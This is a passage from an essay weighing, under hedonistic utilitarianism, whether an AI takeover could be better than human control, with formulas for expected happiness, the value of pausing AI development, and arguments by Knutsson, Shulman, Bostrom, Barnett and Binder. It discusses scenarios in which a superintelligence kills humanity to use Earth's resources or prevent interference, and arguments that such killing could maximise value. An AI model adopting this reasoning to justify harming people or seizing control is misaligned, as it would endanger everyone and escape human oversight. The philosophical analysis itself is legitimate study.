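The reasons against killing humanity are especially strong if the replacements are machines. Someone who kills humanity to make room for machines that turn out to feel nothing has destroyed nearly all the happiness there was, along with the people best placed to correct the mistake. Killing humanity would also add very little happiness if the machines could settle other stars first. Knutsson finds it plausible that a careful and peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by traditional utilitarian standards, since a mistake could prevent vast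 amounts of happiness or create vast suffering.

But these reasons depend on the circumstances. Knutsson points out that an agent might one day be confident enough about what an AI would do that killing everyone would have the highest expected value. An AI might, for example, use our planet as raw material or kill us to stop us from interfering with its plans. Practical objections to killing usually appeal to human ignorance and self-deception, so they are weaker when a superintelligence makes the decision. They do not apply to Suboptimal Paradise, where the killing is certain to produce more happiness.

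Some utilitarians respond that people should not make such calculations, because they do more good by developing a firm disposition never to kill innocent people. Knutsson thinks this fails to answer the objection, because under the theory it is still right to kill everyone whenever doing so has the best results. The best dispositions may also differ between people, and it might be best for a president or dictator to be willing to kill everyone in extreme circumstances. If utilitarians should ever calculate, they should surely do so when the whole future is at stake.

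### Hedging against a mistaken theory

A utilitarian might also refuse to give the AI everything because hedonism could be false. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone unsure about the ethics of creating new beings may have reason to reserve some resources for existing humans, even if she thinks using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

Suppose she gives hedonism a probability $q$, and otherwise accepts a view on which what matters is how well humans do. Let each theory score its favourite policy as 1 and the other theory's favourite as 0. Giving everything to the AIs then has an expected score of $q$, and giving everything to humans has $1 - q$. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise scores 0.9999 according to hedonism and about 0.9 according to the human-centred view, so its expected score is

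$$0.9999\,q + 0.9\,(1 - q)$$

If the utilitarian's confidence in hedonism, $q$, is 0.8, the compromise scores about 0.98, compared with 0.8 for giving everything to the AIs and 0.2 for giving everything to humans. The compromise scores higher than giving everything to the AIs unless she is more than about 99.99% sure of hedonism.

This result depends on scoring both theories on the same scale from 0 to 1. A hedonist might insist on counting units of happiness instead. So many happy beings would then be at stake that even a small chance that hedonism is true could outweigh everything the other theory values. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to this conclusion, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

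Either way, this reason comes from outside hedonism. Hedonism does not require giving weight to rival theories, and someone certain of it would have no reason to hedge. Real people are unlikely to be that certain, so the reply may still be a good one for them.

Uncertainty about whether the AIs feel anything gives a utilitarian who values only happiness a reason for caution, but it does not justify reserving a permanent share of resources for humans. If there is a 90% chance that the AIs are sentient, and sentient AIs would produce 1,000 times as much happiness as humans from the same resources, their expected happiness is 900 times that of humans. A utilitarian who maximises expected happiness would give the AIs everything, unless keeping humans around helped to find out whether the AIs were sentient or made it possible to recover if they were not.

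## Comparing the two futures with numbers

If a hedonist should let an AI have the world's resources whenever it would produce more happiness than humans would, she needs to estimate whether it would. The answer depends on a few quantities that nobody can measure. She can still put guesses into a formula to see which quantities matter most and how wrong her guesses would have to be to change her mind. The inputs used here are illustrative.

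### A formula for each future

Let 1 again be the value of a future in which all available resources go to producing happiness. As before, $w$ is the share that humans devote to happiness on purpose, and $b$ is the by-product happiness from each unit of the rest. The human future is then worth

$$H = w + (1 - w)\,b$$

If an AI takes over, there is a chance $p$ that it devotes everything to happiness. Otherwise it runs machines for some other purpose. They yield by-product happiness at the same rate $b$ if they are sentient, which has probability $c$. The AI future is worth

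$$A = p + (1 - p)\,c\,b$$

Both formulas assume that anyone who aims at happiness produces as much of it as their resources allow, and that humans and AIs would settle the same number of galaxies. If an AI might devote only part of its resources to happiness, $p$ can stand for the expected share.

Few people try to increase the world's total happiness, so suppose $w$ is 0.01. The earlier doubts about whether a superintelligence would aim at happiness suggest a lower figure for $p$, say 0.001. Someone would arrive at roughly this figure if she saw a 10% chance that AIs inherit human values and almost no chance that they care about happiness otherwise. Let $c$ be 0.7, the figure Barnett used as an example. Finally, let $b$ be 0.0001, because happiness that arises by accident is probably much thinner than happiness that somebody designs. Then

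$$H = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0101$$

$$A = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.7 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0011$$

Human control is more than nine times better, although humans waste about 99% of what they have. Nearly all the happiness in both futures comes from the deliberate part, so $c$ hardly matters. Even if AIs were certain to be sentient, $A$ would be about 0.0011.

The AI future is better only if $p$ is greater than

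$$p^* = \frac{H - cb}{1 - cb}$$

which is about 1% here. A hedonist who thinks a superintelligence has a 2% chance of devoting everything to happiness should therefore prefer the AI future, even if she is 98% sure that it would produce almost none.

### Richer by-products, and suffering

Suppose by-product happiness is a thousand times richer, with $b$ at 0.1. This might be right if intense pleasure requires most of an ordinary mind, so that a contented factory worker is not far from the best possible design. The human future is worth 0.109 and the AI future 0.071. The gap is much smaller because about nine-tenths of the happiness under human control is now a by-product, and an AI economy would produce by-products too.

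Most of the remaining gap comes from treating human by-products as certain and AI by-products as only 70% likely. That may be unfair, since a human-run economy would also use AI labour. Barnett expects that if AIs are aligned, whether they are conscious will depend mainly on whether conscious ones produce goods more cheaply. He sees little reason for this to differ between a human economy and an AI one. If machines do all the work in both, $c$ applies to both, and the human future is worth 0.079 and the AI future 0.071. The human figure would be somewhat higher, because the people who consume the goods certainly feel something.

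When both economies have the same by-products, the difference between the futures simplifies to

$$H - A = (w - p)(1 - cb)$$

Richer by-products shrink this difference but cannot reverse it. The future with more deliberately produced happiness is always better, so the AI future is better only if $p$ exceeds $w$.

An AI's workers might also suffer. If $b$ is −0.1 for the AI alone, its future is worth about −0.069, which is worse than an empty universe. The table compares this case with the others.

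| By-product happiness | Human control | AI control | AI value as a fraction of human value | AI wins if $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, with $c$ applied to the AI only | 0.0101 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 1.0% |
| 0.1, with $c$ applied to the AI only | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.65 | 4.2% |
| 0.1, with $c$ applied to both | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.89 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 for humans, −0.1 for the AI | 0.109 | −0.069 | −0.63 | 16.7% |

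Human by-products could also be bad. If people took something like factory farming to other galaxies and $b$ were −0.1 for humans alone, their future would be worth −0.089. A hedonist should then prefer an AI that filled space with unfeeling machines. Any human $b$ below about −0.01 would outweigh the happiness that people created on purpose. That is a small amount of suffering compared with the most pleasure possible, so a hedonist who favours human control needs some confidence that humans would not spread misery.

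### What near-indifference requires

Suppose we count the two futures as "about the same" if the AI future is worth at least 90% as much as the human one. With $w$ at 0.01, $p$ at 0.001, and the same by-products in both, the expected by-product happiness $cb$ would have to be at least 0.074. This means ordinary economic activity would produce more than 7% as much happiness as a deliberate attempt to maximize it. For the AI future to be worth at least 99% as much, $cb$ would have to be at least 0.47.

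If by-products contribute little, the ratio of the two values is roughly $p/w$, so the futures are nearly equal only if $p$ is close to $w$. With $w$ at 1%, $p$ would have to be between 0.9% and 1.1% for the futures to be within 10% of each other. Nobody's estimate of either quantity is that precise, and there would have to be some reason for the two to match. The most likely reason is that AIs inherit human values, but the test of Shah's model showed that even a 50% chance of that leaves the AI future only about half as good as the human one.

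The gap could also close if, as Barnett suggests, AIs might be more conscious than humans or produce more value per unit of matter. Suppose a sentient AI economy yields $k$ times as much happiness per unit of resources as a human economy, so that $cb$ becomes $kcb$. If $b$ is 0.1, the AI future matches the human one when $k$ is about 1.54. This is slightly more than the 1.43 needed to offset the doubt about sentience, because humans also create more happiness on purpose. If $b$ is 0.0001, $k$ would have to be about 130. A human economy that used the same efficient machines would also produce more happiness as a by-product.

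Barnett compares doubts about AI consciousness to doubts about emulated humans, genetically engineered humans or Neanderthals brought back from extinction. He argues that a small chance that such beings felt nothing would not show that they would add less happiness than we do. He is right, but Neanderthals had brains much like ours, so the doubt about a machine is larger.

A hedonist who is unsure about $b$ should average over the possibilities, and the average depends mostly on the high values. If there is a 90% chance that $b$ is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1, its expected value is about 0.01, which gives 0.020 for human control and 0.008 for AI control. The AI future is then worth about 40% as much as the human one, even though she thinks by-products are probably negligible. A 10% chance that the AI's workers would suffer just as intensely would remove nearly all of this gain.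 She could therefore learn a lot by finding out whether efficient machine workers would enjoy their work, suffer or feel nothing.

### How much delay is worth

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years of delay for each percentage point of existential risk assumes that a catastrophe destroys everything. If a takeover keeps a fraction $r = A/H$ of the value, only $1 - r$ of it is at stake. Reducing the risk of takeover by $\Delta$ is then worth a delay of roughly

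$$D = \Delta\,(1 - r)\,T$$

where $T$ is how long the future lasts. For one percentage point and a billion years, this is 10 million × $(1 - r)$ years. At $r = 0.11$ it is 8.9 million years, and at $r = 0.65$ it is 3.5 million. Even at $r = 0.9$, when the AI future is nearly as good as the human one, it is still a million years. If the AI's workers suffer and $r$ is −0.63, the figure rises to about 16 million, because a takeover is then worse than extinction.

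Given these figures, it is very hard to justify ignoring takeover risk on the grounds that the two futures are roughly equal. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the AI future fell short of the human one by at least one part in a million. A hedonist who thinks the AI future is better should draw the opposite conclusion, since $1 - r$ is then negative and lowering the risk of takeover reduces expected happiness.

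The adjustment follows from a broader point in Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). Beckstead argued that Bostrom's reasoning supports maximising humanity's long-term potential, but does not single out existential risk as the best thing to work on, since many other actions might also affect that potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, arguing that many other interventions have comparable expected value.

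The example with thin by-products supports them. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%. Cutting it to 9% adds about 0.00009 to the expected value of the future, the same amount as persuading humanity to devote 1.01% of its resources to happiness instead of 1%. When the people in control would devote almost none of their resources to happiness, a hedonist can gain a lot by changing what they want.

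### When the calculation fails

The billion years in the formula, $T$, is how long the difference between the two futures lasts. If humans avoid a takeover now but lose control to similar AIs a thousand years later, $T$ is only a thousand years. One percentage point is then worth about nine years of delay at $r = 0.11$, and one year at $r = 0.9$. $T$ is also much shorter if some other disaster is likely to end civilisation soon, whoever controls it. The formula also assumes that happiness is produced at full scale from the start, so very little of the billion years can be spent spreading through space.

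Above all, the calculation assumes that delay lowers the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a pause could raise it instead. A pause might push development towards less scrupulous companies or secret military programmes. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance very rapidly once it ended. A pause that raised the risk of takeover by one percentage point would do as much harm as a successful pause would do good.

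A temporary pause might also become a permanent ban. If humans could never settle space without superintelligence, a permanent ban would lose nearly all of the future's value, while a takeover would lose only a fraction $1 - r$ of it. So the better the AI future is, the more a hedonist should worry about a pause becoming permanent. At $r = 0.9$, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point would not justify a pause that had more than a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent. At $r = 0.11$, the limit would be about 0.9%.

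Other dangers continue during a pause as well. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger from launching superintelligence against the background risks that build up while people wait. The model can be adapted to a takeover that keeps some of the value. Let $m$ be the annual chance of extinction from other causes, $\kappa$ the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of takeover, and $P$ the risk of takeover at launch. Waiting a little longer stops being worthwhile when

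$$P = \frac{m}{(m + \kappa)(1 - r)}$$

At that point, the chance of losing everything while waiting just outweighs the gain from a safer launch. Suppose the risk of takeover starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes $\kappa$ about 0.105, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If $r$ is 0.11, people should launch when the takeover risk has fallen to about 1%, after 28 years. If $r$ is 0.9, they should launch when it has fallen to about 9%, after seven years.

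These delays are far shorter than the millions of years in the simpler formula, which gives the longest delay that a given cut in risk could justify. The best length for a pause depends on how fast the risk falls, and a safer launch doesn't require waiting millions of years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. A hedonist who thinks an AI future would keep most of the value should accept an even larger risk.

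### The value of keeping the choice

So far $H$ has been the value of a future in which humans never hand over control. They might do so later, if they found an AI that they had good reason to think would create happiness. Let $h$ be the chance that they eventually hand everything to an AI that does. Human control is then worth

$$h + (1 - h)\,H$$

With $H$ at 0.0101, a 1% chance of such a handover roughly doubles the value of human control, and a 5% chance makes it about six times as great. Most of the value a hedonist expects from human control could therefore come from the chance that humans give it up. An AI that has taken over may never return control, and $p$ already includes any chance that it later comes to care about happiness.

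If human control would produce only a little happiness as a by-product, the same numbers imply that a hedonist doesn't need strong evidence to prefer handing over to an AI to keeping human control forever. A chance of more than about 1% that the AI will devote everything to happiness is enough. But if waiting might raise this chance to 50%, she should wait, because handing over early to the wrong AI would end the search for the right one.

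Barnett, who objects to making human values the standard here, argues that the present generation cannot put off its replacement and can only choose how it happens. People can die of old age and leave the world to the next generation of humans, or they can develop advanced AI. Developing AI risks replacement by AIs, but it might also let people now alive live much longer and keep their values influential.

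A hedonist can accept this description and still want to wait if she thinks later humans are more likely to choose a happy future than an AI that has just seized control is to produce one. If she thought the reverse, $h$ would be small and $p$ large, and the same formulas would imply that she should prefer the AI.

One commenter on Barnett's 2024 post restated the case for keeping options open in a way that did not depend on species. A weak, badly designed AI might cause extinction or lock in poor values, preventing more capable AIs from arising. Even someone who wants AI successors should therefore want to keep better ones possible. Another commenter said that if people had locked in their values 200 years ago, we might still have slavery. That is a reason to avoid making any permanent decision too soon, including a decision to keep humans in control permanently.

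### People alive now

The result is different if we count only people now alive. About 680 million of them would die during Barnett's ten-year pause, which would cut the risk from AI by one percentage point. He added that even a two-year pause would not be worthwhile for the same cut in risk, because about 136 million people, or 1.7% of the population, would die in those two years.

Bostrom works out what the trade-off means for life expectancy. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once, with a probability $x$ of killing everyone, would increase life expectancy if

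$$1400\,(1 - x) > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

Launching now or never are not the only choices, so Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch when safety work gradually lowers the risk. Let $m_0$ be the annual death rate before launch, 1/40, and $m_1$ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. His formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

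$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \kappa}$$

If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, this is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait for people now alive is about eight months, compared with 28 years on the total view when $r$ was 0.11. The wait is shorter because 2.5% of people die each year in this model, while the assumed risk of extinction from other causes is only 0.1% a year. The two calculations also treat catastrophe differently, since death ends everything for the people who die, whereas on the total view a takeover may leave some happiness for others.

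Binder warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity. For example, a company whose leaders expected to benefit personally from longer lives might use better safety methods to launch sooner.

The best date also varies from person to person. By Barnett's figures, a typical 25-year-old American man has about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turns 45, so he can wait longer than an 80-year-old. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour shorter delays. But effective treatments for ageing might arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could make a much later launch best. One critic objected that he never estimated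 how likely such treatments were, though they could change his conclusion.

The results also depend on how much people value extra years of life and extra wealth. In a model by the economist Chad Jones, which Barnett cites, people whose satisfaction keeps rising with the logarithm of their consumption may accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. People who soon get little from additional wealth are far more cautious, but they too will accept large risks if AI would also lower death rates, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more years of life.

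Bostrom thinks the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers could probably reduce the risk fastest once they had the finished system to study. This advice is useful to a hedonist too, since a year of delay is worth more to her when it lowers the risk more. But on the total view, she would often have reason to pause longer.

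In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström criticised *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, another critic expected people to use its calculations as vague support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's focus on existing people as his overall view, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In the forum version, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse timing from the point of view of all possible future people, but had left this for later work that might never get done.

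For a hedonist who accepts the total view, the deaths during a pause count for little only because the far future is so large. If the choice of who controls the world affected only Earth, and only for the next thousand years, those deaths could outweigh the benefit of pausing. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would make 100 billion lives. If an AI future were half as good as a human one, cutting the risk of it by one percentage point would be worth 500 million of those lives, which is fewer than the 680 million people who would die during Barnett's ten-year pause.
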